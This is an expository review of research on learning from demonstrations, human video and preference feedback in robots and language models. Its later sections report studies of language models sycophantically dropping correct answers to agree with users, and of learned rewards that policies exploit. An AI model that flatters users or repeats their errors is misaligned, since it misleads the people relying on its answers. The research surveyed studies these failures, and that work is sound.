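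In one of their tasks, agents had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, earning a point for each correct prediction and a penalty for each error. Agents trained with moderately noisy experts improved over the generations and eventually outperformed those experts. Agents trained with very accurate experts improved less, which Cook and colleagues attribute to relying too much on others. If the experts were too random, the agents didn't learn to use them at all. In a navigation task with a hidden sequence of goals, the best training experts were more accurate but still imperfect. Even there, scores usually dipped in the last attempt or two, when the agents were mostly on their own.

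These results support the idea that an agent needs to see experts make mistakes. But Cook and colleagues didn't pair their agents with an anti-expert, and a partner that is always wrong is a harder problem than one that is occasionally wrong. A test by Ndousse and colleagues also lacked an anti-expert. Two agents that moved at random joined the experts in the maze, and the learners still outperformed the comparison agents, but random movement is probably easier to recognize as useless than steady movement in the wrong direction.

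### When watching adds nothing

Even a reliable expert may not help a learner. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, placed learners beside trained experts in a game modeled on Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, earning points for up to 22 achievements. In the control condition, the experts were present but invisible, so learners could still use any tools the experts left behind. Some learners also had to predict what the other players would do, as in the work of Ndousse and colleagues.

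| What the learner could see | Achievements without the prediction task | Achievements with the prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 15.44 | not tested |
| Experts throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| Experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |

The variation within each condition was about 1.3 achievements, so none of these differences means much. CT was −0.056 without the prediction task and −0.010 with it, both indistinguishable from zero.

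Ye and colleagues suggest that the agents were rarely close enough to watch one another. Rewarding the agents for staying close kept them together but lowered their achievements, perhaps because they explored less and gathered fewer resources. Another likely reason is that the learners had little left to learn from the experts, who averaged 15.84 achievements, only 0.4 more than learners that couldn't see them. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, an agent without an expert had to risk penalties to learn what the expert's movements would have shown it.

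The agents did benefit from one another in a different way, by using crafting tables that others had built. An agent can do this without having seen anyone build the table. In a separate experiment with four learners and no experts, another agent had built more than 90 percent of the tables that agents used, compared with the 75 percent expected if they had chosen tables at random.

### Learning from simple cues

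An agent can learn something useful from an expert without inferring the expert's goals, although the sphere-visiting agent might have done better if it had worked out its partner's goal. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners that searched a small maze for rewards of different sizes. An expert was present for the first 10 episodes and absent for the next 10.

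The learners used the expert in one of two simple ways. Some were drawn toward wherever the expert was, a method called decision biasing. Others used value shaping, which adds a fixed bonus, κ, to the learner's estimate Q of how good an action is whenever the expert takes that action a in a place s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ

Keßler and colleagues combined each method with two kinds of learner. A model-free learner stores only how well each action has worked in each place. A model-based learner also learns where each action leads and uses this to practice on simulated moves between real ones.

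While the expert was present, all four combinations did better than learners without an expert. After it left, the score of the model-free learner that had been drawn toward the expert dropped sharply, below even that of a model-free learner that had always been alone. It had seen little of the maze beyond the expert's paths. The model-based learner that had also been drawn toward the expert kept improving and eventually did best of all, because it could use its map to plan new routes. Both learners that used value shaping held steady.

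The model-based learners also learned maps closer to the expert's than a solitary learner's map was. They never tried to infer what the expert knew, but following it took them to the right places. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards after the expert left, some of the bonuses became misleading and scores dropped, but the model-based learners recovered because they were still updating their estimates from their own rewards. The sphere-visiting agent's network no longer changed after training, so it could adapt only through its memory.

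Keßler and colleagues didn't include a learner that infers goals, so we can't tell from their simulations how much such inference would have added. The expert was also looking for the same rewards as the learners, so whatever was good for the expert was good for them. This may not hold for a robot that fetches drinks for other people, since a bonus for reaching toward the mug would teach it to value mugs even when the next person wants juice.

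## Human hands as labels in video and robot training

To teach a model to find cups, researchers usually draw boxes around cups in thousands of pictures. A hand in a video can supply a label without anyone having to write one. Someone drinking from a cup has a hand near it, so a system that can find the hand can also estimate roughly where the cup is. Many video collections already come with a short description of what the person is doing.

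In *Activity Driven Weakly Supervised Object Detection*, Yang, Mahajan and colleagues used descriptions of people's actions to train an object detector without any boxes around objects. For each training clip, software proposes up to 700 regions that might contain the object, and existing programs locate the person's joints. The model learns which joints matter for each action, such as a hand for drinking or a foot for kicking, and where the object usually is relative to them. Regions near the expected place then get more weight when the model learns what an object, such as a cup, looks like.

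On Charades, a collection of videos of everyday activities, the detector scored 8.76 out of 100 on mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects and penalizes false alarms, compared with 3.60 without the information about the person. Both scores are low, but the best earlier method in the comparison reached only 2.83. Using the person's position raised the score from 7.76 to 18.07 for refrigerators, but only from 1.62 to 2.37 for televisions, which people watch from across the room.

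The detector needs the person only during training. Afterward it finds the cup by its appearance, so in principle it can find one in an empty kitchen. But the test pictures came from the same collection of people's activities, so the scores don't measure how well it works when nobody is there.

### Where to touch an object at rest

A robot that has found a mug still needs to know how to pick it up. *Grounded Human-Object Interaction Hotspots from Video (Extended Abstract)* (Nagarajan, Feichtenhofer and Grauman, 2019) presents a method that learns from video which parts of an object people use, then marks those parts in a picture of an object at rest. For training, it needs only the names of the action and the object in each clip.

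First, a network learns to recognize actions such as opening or cutting. But it responds mainly to signs of an action in progress, such as an approaching hand, so this training isn't enough for an image of a closed refrigerator in an empty kitchen, which shows no such signs.

A second network therefore learns to predict how the object would look to the first network if someone were using it. It receives a picture of the object at rest. Its target is the video frame in which the action recognizer is most confident, for example when someone is pulling the refrigerator door. Training reduces the difference between the two:

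error = ‖P(F(x_rest)) − P(x_active)‖

Here x_rest and x_active are the features the system computes from the two pictures, F is the second network, and P condenses the features into a summary without their positions. The action recognizer must also identify the right action from the predicted features. The network never draws a hand because it works with features, not pixels.

Finally, the method calculates which parts of the resting picture raise the score for a given action:

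heat map = Σₖ max(0, ∂y/∂xₖ × xₖ)

In this formula, y is the score for the action, xₖ is one channel of the picture's features, and ∂y/∂xₖ measures how much the score would change if that channel changed slightly. For "open", the map should be brightest at the refrigerator's handle.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared these maps with maps that people had drawn after watching someone use the object. On product-review videos, their maps had an error of 1.43, where 0 would be a perfect match. The best program for predicting which parts of a picture stand out had an error of 1.90, and an ordinary action recognizer had one of 8.57. A method trained on hand-drawn maps did better, at 1.20. On first-person kitchen videos, their maps were only slightly better than those from the best program for predicting what stands out (1.26 against 1.35).

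The method also worked on kinds of objects that were not in its training videos. For instance, clips of people opening microwaves helped it predict how to open a refrigerator. But no robot used the maps in these tests, and the maps record only what people usually do. A bright patch on a mug's handle shows how to pick up the mug, but not whether anyone wants it.

### Hands in training, a gripper at work

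A robot that learns from human video faces a distribution shift when it starts work, because its training images contain hands but its own camera shows a gripper. In *Giving Robots a Hand*, Kim, Wu and Finn (2023) strapped a camera to a person's forearm and mounted the same camera on a robot arm. They then blanked out the top 36 percent of every image to hide the hand or gripper.

A separate network inferred what the person's hand did from the change between consecutive frames, because the masked videos don't show it directly. For example, if objects drift to the right in the picture, the arm is moving left. The network learned this from recordings of an operator moving a robot freely. The researchers then trained policies by behavioral cloning on a narrow set of robot demonstrations and a more varied set of human videos.

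The eight experiments covered six kinds of task: reaching, grasping, moving a cube to a plate, stacking, clearing a plate and packing toys. In settings that the robot demonstrations had not covered, policies trained with masked human videos succeeded 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.2 percent for policies trained on robot demonstrations alone. When the human videos showed a longer task than the robot demonstrations did, the average success rates were 58.8 and 0 percent, respectively.

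Much of this gain probably comes from the extra settings and tasks in the human videos. The mask's effect is clearer in a comparison across seven test conditions. With the same human and robot demonstrations, success was 54.3 percent with the mask and 24.3 percent without it.

Masking also prevented the robot from seeing whether its gripper was holding anything, so Kim and colleagues gave the policy an input indicating whether the gripper was open or closed. Without this input, success fell to 28.6 percent, and robots that had already grasped a cube often kept trying to grasp it instead of lifting it. The researchers took the gripper's state from the previous step's command, the kind of input that encouraged copying in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. It helped here, perhaps because a single bit about the gripper reveals little about where the arm should go next. The mask can also hide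 objects smaller than about 1.5 centimeters.

### Painting in a robot

In *Phantom*, Lepert, Fang and Bohg (2025) replaced the hand in the video instead of hiding it, and trained robots without any robot demonstrations. Their software estimates the hand's pose in each frame and converts it into a command for the gripper to move to the midpoint between the tips of the thumb and index finger and open as wide as the distance between them. The software then removes the human arm from the picture, fills in the background and draws a virtual robot arm in the same pose. When the real robot runs, the software draws the virtual arm over it so that the images match those from training.

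The researchers compared this with other ways of editing the images. They collected 250 to 350 human videos per task and gave each policy 25 attempts.

| Training images | Move a book | Stack cups | Tie a rope | Rotate a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm painted out, robot drawn in | 92% | 72% | 64% | 72% |
| Arm blacked out, robot drawn in | 92% | 52% | 60% | 76% |
| Arm blacked out, red line drawn in | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
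| Unedited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Drawing in a robot mattered more than how the software removed the arm. Blacking the arm out made the robot 73 percent slower on average, because another model had to generate a hand-shaped mask while the robot worked. The red line comes from a method that also uses robot data, so its failure here doesn't show that the full method fails.

The conversion loses whatever a two-fingered gripper can't reproduce, and demonstrators had to pinch objects between thumb and index finger. Finger positions also don't show how firmly a person is gripping. To stop objects from slipping, Lepert and colleagues set the narrowest fifth of the gripper openings in each recording to fully closed.

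Other systems edit first-person video in a similar way, and each has to supply something the hand doesn't show. *H2R* (2025) prepares videos for pretraining, but a hand doesn't determine the pose of a whole robot arm, so the researchers choose plausible values for the remaining joints. *Ego2Robot* (2026) produces training data for 15 types of robot. It has to find a place where the robot's base could have stood and adjust the speed, because people's hands move much faster than robots under remote control. *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent Interactions* (2026) concentrates on preserving where the hand touched the object and on hiding the parts of the gripper that should be behind something else.

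*HumanEgo* (2026) trains a two-armed robot from minutes of video recorded with camera glasses. Besides drawing in a virtual gripper, it gives the policy the relative positions of the hands and objects. *EgoKit* (2026) reports that an arm running the released policy in simulation put a loaf on a plate in 47 of 61 recorded layouts (77 percent).

Replacing the hand with a virtual gripper in the same position corrects a difference in appearance but doesn't address the copycat problem, because the gripper still shows where the demonstrator was heading. Replacing hands would also be wrong for a kitchen robot that is supposed to notice when another person reaches for something.

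### Teachers who mark what matters

Editing out the hand doesn't tell a robot which object the demonstrator cared about. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, give the example of a robot that learns to pick up a cup while a bowl always stands beside it. Suppose the bowl is always 20 centimeters to the left of the cup. "Go to the cup" and "go 20 centimeters to the right of the bowl" then describe the same movement in every demonstration, as does any weighted average of the two. For a linear policy, Dai and colleagues express the problem as

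M(W* + V) = MW* whenever MV = 0

M contains the inputs from all the demonstrations, W* is the teacher's true rule, and V is any change to the rule whose effects cancel out in those demonstrations. Adding more demonstrations with the same arrangement won't reveal V. If someone moves the bowl, the effects no longer cancel out, and the robot reaches for the wrong place.

A teacher can show a robot which object matters by marking it. In *RECON*, Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues had the teacher attach a small location beacon to the relevant object. The robot condenses each camera image into a short list of features, and it is trained so that these features predict both the teacher's action and the beacon's reading. After training, the robot no longer needs the beacon.

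In their experiment, one expert taught a robot arm to carry toast to a blue plate while a red bowl stood elsewhere on the table. The researchers tested each policy on 20 layouts. After four demonstrations, the robot without beacon data still confused the plate with the bowl, while the robot with beacon data had learned to focus on the plate. Its training included four seconds in which the teacher moved the bowl and left the beacon on the plate, so that the bowl's position varied independently of the plate's.

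The beacon and the extra recording increased the teaching time from about 66 to 75 seconds. Without them, the robot needed more than six demonstrations to do as well, which would take over 100 seconds in all. In a simulated task, even a beacon on a neighboring object helped, because its position was related to the right object's. Random placement and very noisy readings made the robot perform worse than one without beacons.

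Dai and colleagues use printed markers that a camera can locate, and let the teacher name relevant things aloud. Speech helps with features that have no useful position, such as whether a light is on. Software finds the marked and named objects and blacks out the rest of each training image. A network learns the task from these masked images, with some of its features tied to the markers' positions. A second network then learns to compute the same features from full images, so the robot can work without markers or speech.

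The researchers also paint the markers out of the training images, because the robot could otherwise come to depend on seeing them, which would make the teacher's help another shortcut. The method relies on the teacher to mention everything relevant, since the mask hides whatever the teacher leaves out.

In the user study, ten people had five minutes to teach a robot to place a cup under a coffee machine by demonstration alone, and another five minutes to teach it with markers and speech added. They gave about 11 demonstrations without markers and speech and 9 with them. The researchers pooled the participants' data, trained each method on about seven minutes' worth, and tested it in nine table arrangements. They repeated the whole process three times. The robot succeeded more than 77 percent of the time with markers and speech, and about 40 percent with ordinary behavioral cloning.

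The difference is large, but it rests on 27 attempts per method, and because the attempts were pooled, we can't tell how well any one participant taught the robot. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before. Participants rated the markers and speech as intuitive, but the analysis compared their ratings with the scale's midpoint, not with ratings of ordinary teaching. Other researchers track a teacher's gaze for a similar purpose. People who choose between two outcomes can also give a reason for their choice.

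### Guessing the action from the object

Models can also rely too little on what a person does. Yang and colleagues used an action to find an object, but many video models guess the action from the object. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that have to name both the action and the object. If most training clips with drawers show someone opening one, a model may label a clip "opening" when the person is closing the drawer.

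A single frame is often enough to recognize a drawer, but telling opening from closing takes several frames in the right order, so the object is easier to pick up than the action. In one experiment, a network learned objects faster than actions even when the training clips included every combination of ten actions and ten objects. The researchers then tied each action to a particular object in training and tested the model on other combinations. Its accuracy on actions fell below chance, as would happen if it kept naming the action that usually went with the object.

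Ahn and colleagues found the same tendency in C2C, an existing model, on a dataset with 161 actions and 248 objects. Among its errors on new combinations of familiar actions and objects, the share in which it named a combination it had already seen rose from 53 to 63 percent during training. It often confused folding with unfolding. Its features for an action also barely changed when the clip ran backward, with a similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the features point in the same direction.

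Their remedy penalizes the model for producing similar features for a clip and its reversal, and for confidently guessing an action from shuffled frames. It also creates new combinations by blending an object from one clip into the moving parts of another. In one version of C2C, this raised accuracy on new combinations from 30.1 to 33.9 percent and lowered it on familiar ones from 46.3 to 45.0 percent. On kitchen videos, accuracy rose from 21.6 to 28.4 percent on new combinations and fell from 42.7 to 39.7 percent on familiar ones. Some loss on familiar combinations is expected, because the object does help predict the action in those cases.

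### Following the scene instead of the instruction

Unlike those video models, which misidentify what a person did, a robot can misinterpret what a person asked for if the scene alone was enough to identify the task in training. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three large robot policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, but all three reached for a can of cola.

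The policies had trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million robot recordings from many separate datasets. The spoon task and the cola task came from different datasets. A policy that can recognize a dataset from its background or camera angle can narrow down the task without using the instruction. For two datasets with no scenes or tasks in common, Xing and colleagues measure how closely scene and task go together:

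Ī = 4/(C + 4)

C is the total variety of scenes and tasks within the two datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one camera angle and one task, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the angle identifies the task. If each has four equally common angles and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and Ī is one third. The angle still identifies the dataset, but the policy needs the instruction to choose among that dataset's four tasks.

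More variety doesn't help if it creates new links between tasks and incidental details. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, one policy's success on new pairings of task and angle dropped to zero.

They also trained π0, a large pretrained policy, on a real robot with two objects, each filmed from a different angle. When the researchers paired the instruction for one object with the angle used for the other, the robot succeeded 20 percent of the time. Adding recordings of a third object from both angles raised success to 75 percent and lowered a score for how much the robot relied on the angle from 0.6 to 0. Adding artificially generated views from the missing angles raised success to 55 percent. As Spencer and colleagues recommended for imitators, the researchers kept the misleading input and added examples that made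 it less useful as a shortcut.

The training data don't fully determine whether a policy takes the shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same two simulated tasks, each task with its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. π0 attempted the task that matched the angle in 99 percent of trials, whereas SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, never did. Although SmolVLA avoided the shortcut, it completed the requested task only 10 percent of the time.

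Their remedy, task scrubbing, resembles the adversarial training that Wen and colleagues used against copying, but here the adversary is a classifier trained to identify the task from the policy's visual features. Because these features keep changing during training, the instruction becomes a more stable guide to the task. The features still contain task information afterward, since new classifiers could still identify the task from them.

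| Policy, with camera angles exchanged | Completed the requested task: before → after scrubbing | Attempted the task that matched the angle: before → after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |

The average for π0.5, a later version of π0, combines very different results from three training runs. Scrubbing worked in two, but in the third the policy still followed the angle about 90 percent of the time. Its success on the original pairings also fell, from 66 to 45 percent.

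In an experiment on a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues paired each instruction, to place a cup on the left or on the right, with a cup color and a background. When they broke this pairing, one version of SmolVLA followed the visual cues instead of the instruction in every trial. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all 40 trials.

Scrubbing requires a label for each task, and the experiments used at most two tasks at a time. The researchers also chose the strength of the scrubbing partly based on a policy's performance on the exchanged pairings. Designers would therefore need to know in advance which visual cue was misleading their robot. If they knew that, they could also record bridging examples like those of Xing and colleagues, if they could afford to.

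## Experiments on learning preferences from choices and conversations

People can choose the better of two recordings or two chatbot answers instead of demonstrating a task, and a reward model learns from their choices. Choosing takes little effort, but each choice gives the model at most one bit of information and doesn't reveal what the person liked about the option they chose.

### From choices to scores

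Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers option B to option A:

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the reward of an option, which for a recording is the sum of the rewards of its steps. Suppose a clip in which the robot hands over a mug has a reward of 3, and a clip in which it spills the tea has a reward of 1. People then pick the first clip with a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88 percent. Rewards of 13 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. This is the noisy-rationality formula with β set to 1.

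Training finds the rewards that make people's choices most probable. If people picked the successful clip over another in 90 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward between the two is ln 9, or about 2.2. But a reward model also has to score clips that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features such as positions and speeds, including any that merely happen to predict people's choices.

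### The spoon behind the head

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the consequences in three simulated tasks. A two-jointed arm had to touch a target, and other robots had to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers generated the choices from each task's true reward function, so no people took part. They compared every pair of 324 recordings of varying quality, which gave 52,326 comparisons per task. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

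| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each reward model scored the failing policy above the successful one, so undertraining the policies doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the failing policy scored 277 and the successful one scored 124. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward predicts choices well but a policy that optimizes it behaves badly.

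In the feeding task, one input was the spoon's position minus the mouth's position. Most recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, where this difference was negative and rose toward zero as the spoon got closer. "Higher is better" and "closer to zero is better" therefore ranked most recordings the same way. The reward model learned something like "higher is better", so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

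The arm was supposed to touch a target, but it folded up and spun instead. Fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the policy could collect a lot of learned reward by spinning much faster than the arm had in any typical recording. Optimizing the reward caused this distribution shift. The accuracy test missed both problems because it used the same kind of recordings as the training data.

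Removing distractors, the inputs that the true reward doesn't use, greatly improved the arm's performance. Removing them didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the robot needs. Hiding a relevant input was worse. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4 percent of the time. A policy trained on the true reward, also without observing the food, succeeded 99 percent of the time.

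Noisy choices also made the policies do far worse, even though test accuracy stayed the same or rose. The researchers simulated a person who follows the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always picking the better recording. This made about 3 percent of the choices wrong in the datasets they checked.

These models went wrong even though the simulated choices depended only on reward, so the cause wasn't the confusion of means with ends that Marklund and colleagues describe. More data helped with feeding, where going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised success from 6 to 60 percent, but success at scratching never exceeded 1.3 percent. In another task, which used a simulated running robot, the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, and the reward model learned it roughly correctly from the larger datasets.

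Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, give a mathematical reason why data alone may not be enough. In a simplified model, a misleading feature can gain influence by being more common in the winning options or by varying together with a feature that people care about. Both patterns depend on where the comparisons come from, so collecting more from the same source does not remove them.

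### When the person choosing also wrote the question

Companies often collect comparisons during ordinary use, when a user types a question, gets two answers and picks one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the user then influences both the question and the choice. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialized questions and prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that technical answers are better for medical questions, and a worried parent who asks one would then get an answer written for a doctor. Expertise is a confounder here, as is any aim that affects both what people ask and which answers they like.

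To study this, the researchers used a collection of conversations from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In one part, people judged how helpful the answers were. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged how harmless the results were. The two groups therefore wrote very different prompts. An augmented version of the collection adds artificial judgments, so that each pair of answers has a verdict for both aims. This let the researchers control the overlap between the groups with a single parameter:

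ρ = P(type of prompt matches the person's aim)

When ρ is 1, people who care about helpfulness judge only answers to the first kind of prompt, as in the original data. When ρ is 0.5, what people care about is unrelated to the kind of prompt.

They compared three designs that all used the person's aim. The base model received the aim as one more input. The multihead model first summarized the text without using the aim, then applied a separate scorer for each aim. The adversarial model also learned to keep the aim out of the summary, with an adversary like the one Wen and colleagues used to hide the previous action. The table shows accuracy on new cases in which the prompt didn't match the aim, where guessing would give 50 percent.

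| ρ in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With no overlap in the training data, all three designs scored close to chance on these cases, though they scored 64 to 68 percent when prompt and aim matched. The data contained no example of what a person who cares about helpfulness would choose on the other kind of prompt, and a better design can't supply that information. When a tenth of the examples paired an aim with the other kind of prompt, the adversarial model gained more than five points.

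These accuracies are all modest, and the crossed examples had artificial labels. The models also knew each person's aim, which a company collecting users' choices usually wouldn't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest assigning prompts to people at random, or asking people to explain their choices.

### Adding reasons to choices

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested the second suggestion in robot simulations. Suppose someone wants a robot to fetch a box big enough for toys, and every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. The person's choices fit a preference for large boxes and a preference for red boxes equally well. A short reason, such as "because the box is larger", shows that the preference is for size.

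Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a list of numbers, ψ. Another network turns each recording into a list of the same length, φ. The method then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The reward is the sum of two scores, one for each part. Training requires the first score to explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the second score to be the same for both recordings, so that color, for example, can't decide the comparison.

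The researchers tested this with tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same color within each training task. The researchers then swapped the colors and measured how often the reward model still scored the right recording higher. The results here are for the stricter version.

| Test with colors swapped | Choices only | Choices with reasons |
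|---|---|---|
| Picking up, two training tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Placing, two training tasks | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Picking up, four training tasks | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Pulling, four training tasks | 90.7% | 86.0% |
| Picking up, four training tasks, camera images | 53.3% | 96.0% |

The reasons and the split both matter. A simpler method that used the reasons only for an additional score reached 62.0 percent on the first of these tests. In a separate experiment, reward models trained on three tasks and tested on recordings of a fourth reached 54.7 percent accuracy with choices alone and 66.3 percent with the stricter version. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the choices also worked fairly well, with 78.3 percent accuracy at picking up the cube.

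Programs generated both the choices and the reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason always named the feature that the test later separated from color. People may give vague or mistaken reasons, or leave out the one that mattered most. Reasons also made the model worse at pulling, and Hwang and colleagues haven't tried the method on real robots.

### A user's opinion in the prompt

Sycophancy is when a language assistant agrees with a user's stated view more than the evidence justifies. Researchers measure it by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. For example, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) takes a probability problem and adds a section that begins "My take: In my opinion the right answer is" and gives a wrong answer with a justification.

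A model may change its answer because the opinion had a strong effect or because it was unsure to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two using the probabilities a model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question:

gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

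Suppose one model assigns 80 percent probability to its own answer and 10 percent to the suggested one, a gap of 2.1 in log probability. Another assigns them 50 and 25 percent, a gap of 0.7. If the suggestion reduces both gaps by 1.5, only the second model changes its answer. A model may therefore change its answers less often just because it was more confident in them to begin with.

The researchers tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training, varying a single inserted sentence. Even base models, which have learned only to continue text, moved further toward an answer from a professor than toward one from an unreliable source. Later training changed the size of these effects and made the models firmer in their answers.

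The result was different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. If the objection named another option, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model weighing evidence would keep its firmly held answers more often.

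*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested whether the user has a special influence on models' answers. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic were given multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong option. The models also followed such claims from sources other than the user, and they followed apparently credible sources far more often than the user. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's. However, an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

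They also varied who would see the answer. The prompt told the model either that the user would see it and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions, so the effect didn't depend on the models expecting the user to see the answer. The habit could still have started as a way to get approval, because a model that learned to agree while people were rating it might continue when they weren't.

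### Tastes, private knowledge and mistakes

An assistant is often right to defer to what the user says. If a user says they like weak tea, that settles how strong their tea should be. If they say their kettle leaks, they know something the assistant can't observe. But if they say water boils at 90 degrees Celsius at sea level, they are wrong, and the assistant should tell them. The wording may be nearly the same in all three cases ("I think the kettle leaks", "I think water boils at 90 degrees"), so the assistant can't rely on the phrase "I think" to decide when to defer.

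A user's opinion on a factual question can be useful evidence even when the user gives no reasons for it. Suppose there are two possible answers, an assistant is right 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the user's. If a user who is right 60 percent of the time disagrees, the assistant's answer still has a 73 percent chance of being correct, so the assistant should keep it but be less confident. If the user is right 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to 31 percent and the assistant should switch to the user's answer.

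Shapira and colleagues judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user expresses a view, the model shifts toward it, and the shift compromises independent judgment or needed correction. A shift in response to new evidence meets the first two conditions but not the third. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) likewise relates conformity to how uncertain the model was.

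*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) compares two instructions. Someone preparing for a debate asks for arguments in favor of school uniforms, and a doctor asks for a report supporting a patient's discharge on the grounds that the symptoms show no serious risk. An assistant can simply help with the first request, but it should question the doctor's premise if it has reason to think the symptoms point to something worse.

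### How approval can reward agreement

Suppose people compare two answers that are equally correct, and 60 percent choose the one that agrees with the user. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to an answer's reward. Suppose also that the subject is so difficult that people pick a correct answer over a wrong one only 55 percent of the time. Correctness then adds 0.20. If the two values are summed, an answer that repeats the user's mistake scores 0.41 and one that corrects it scores 0.20, so an assistant trained on this reward would learn to repeat mistakes.

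*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general proof, identifying a bias in people's judgments that predicts when a learned reward will favor agreement over correctness. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains an assistant using a reward model built from people's choices. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts evidence of such a bias from Sharma and colleagues, who found that people in Anthropic's comparison data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

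But most of the agreement may not come from approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after pretraining on general text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after preference training on comparisons. The first test measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user argues against it. The second measures agreement with the user's opinions, where 50 percent would be neutral. The third measures validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's assumptions in personal advice and similar conversations.

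| Test and model | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up answers, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Giving up answers, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Giving up answers, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
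| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from a further training stage that rewards answers a program can check. In each model's internal activity, there was also a direction associated with sycophantic answers. In the comparison data, the preferred answers lay further along this direction than the rejected ones, as the approval account predicts. But the examples used for fine-tuning were about as sycophantic on average, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

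Approval could still have had an indirect effect, because many of the fine-tuning examples were written by larger models that had been through preference training. The three models in the study are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

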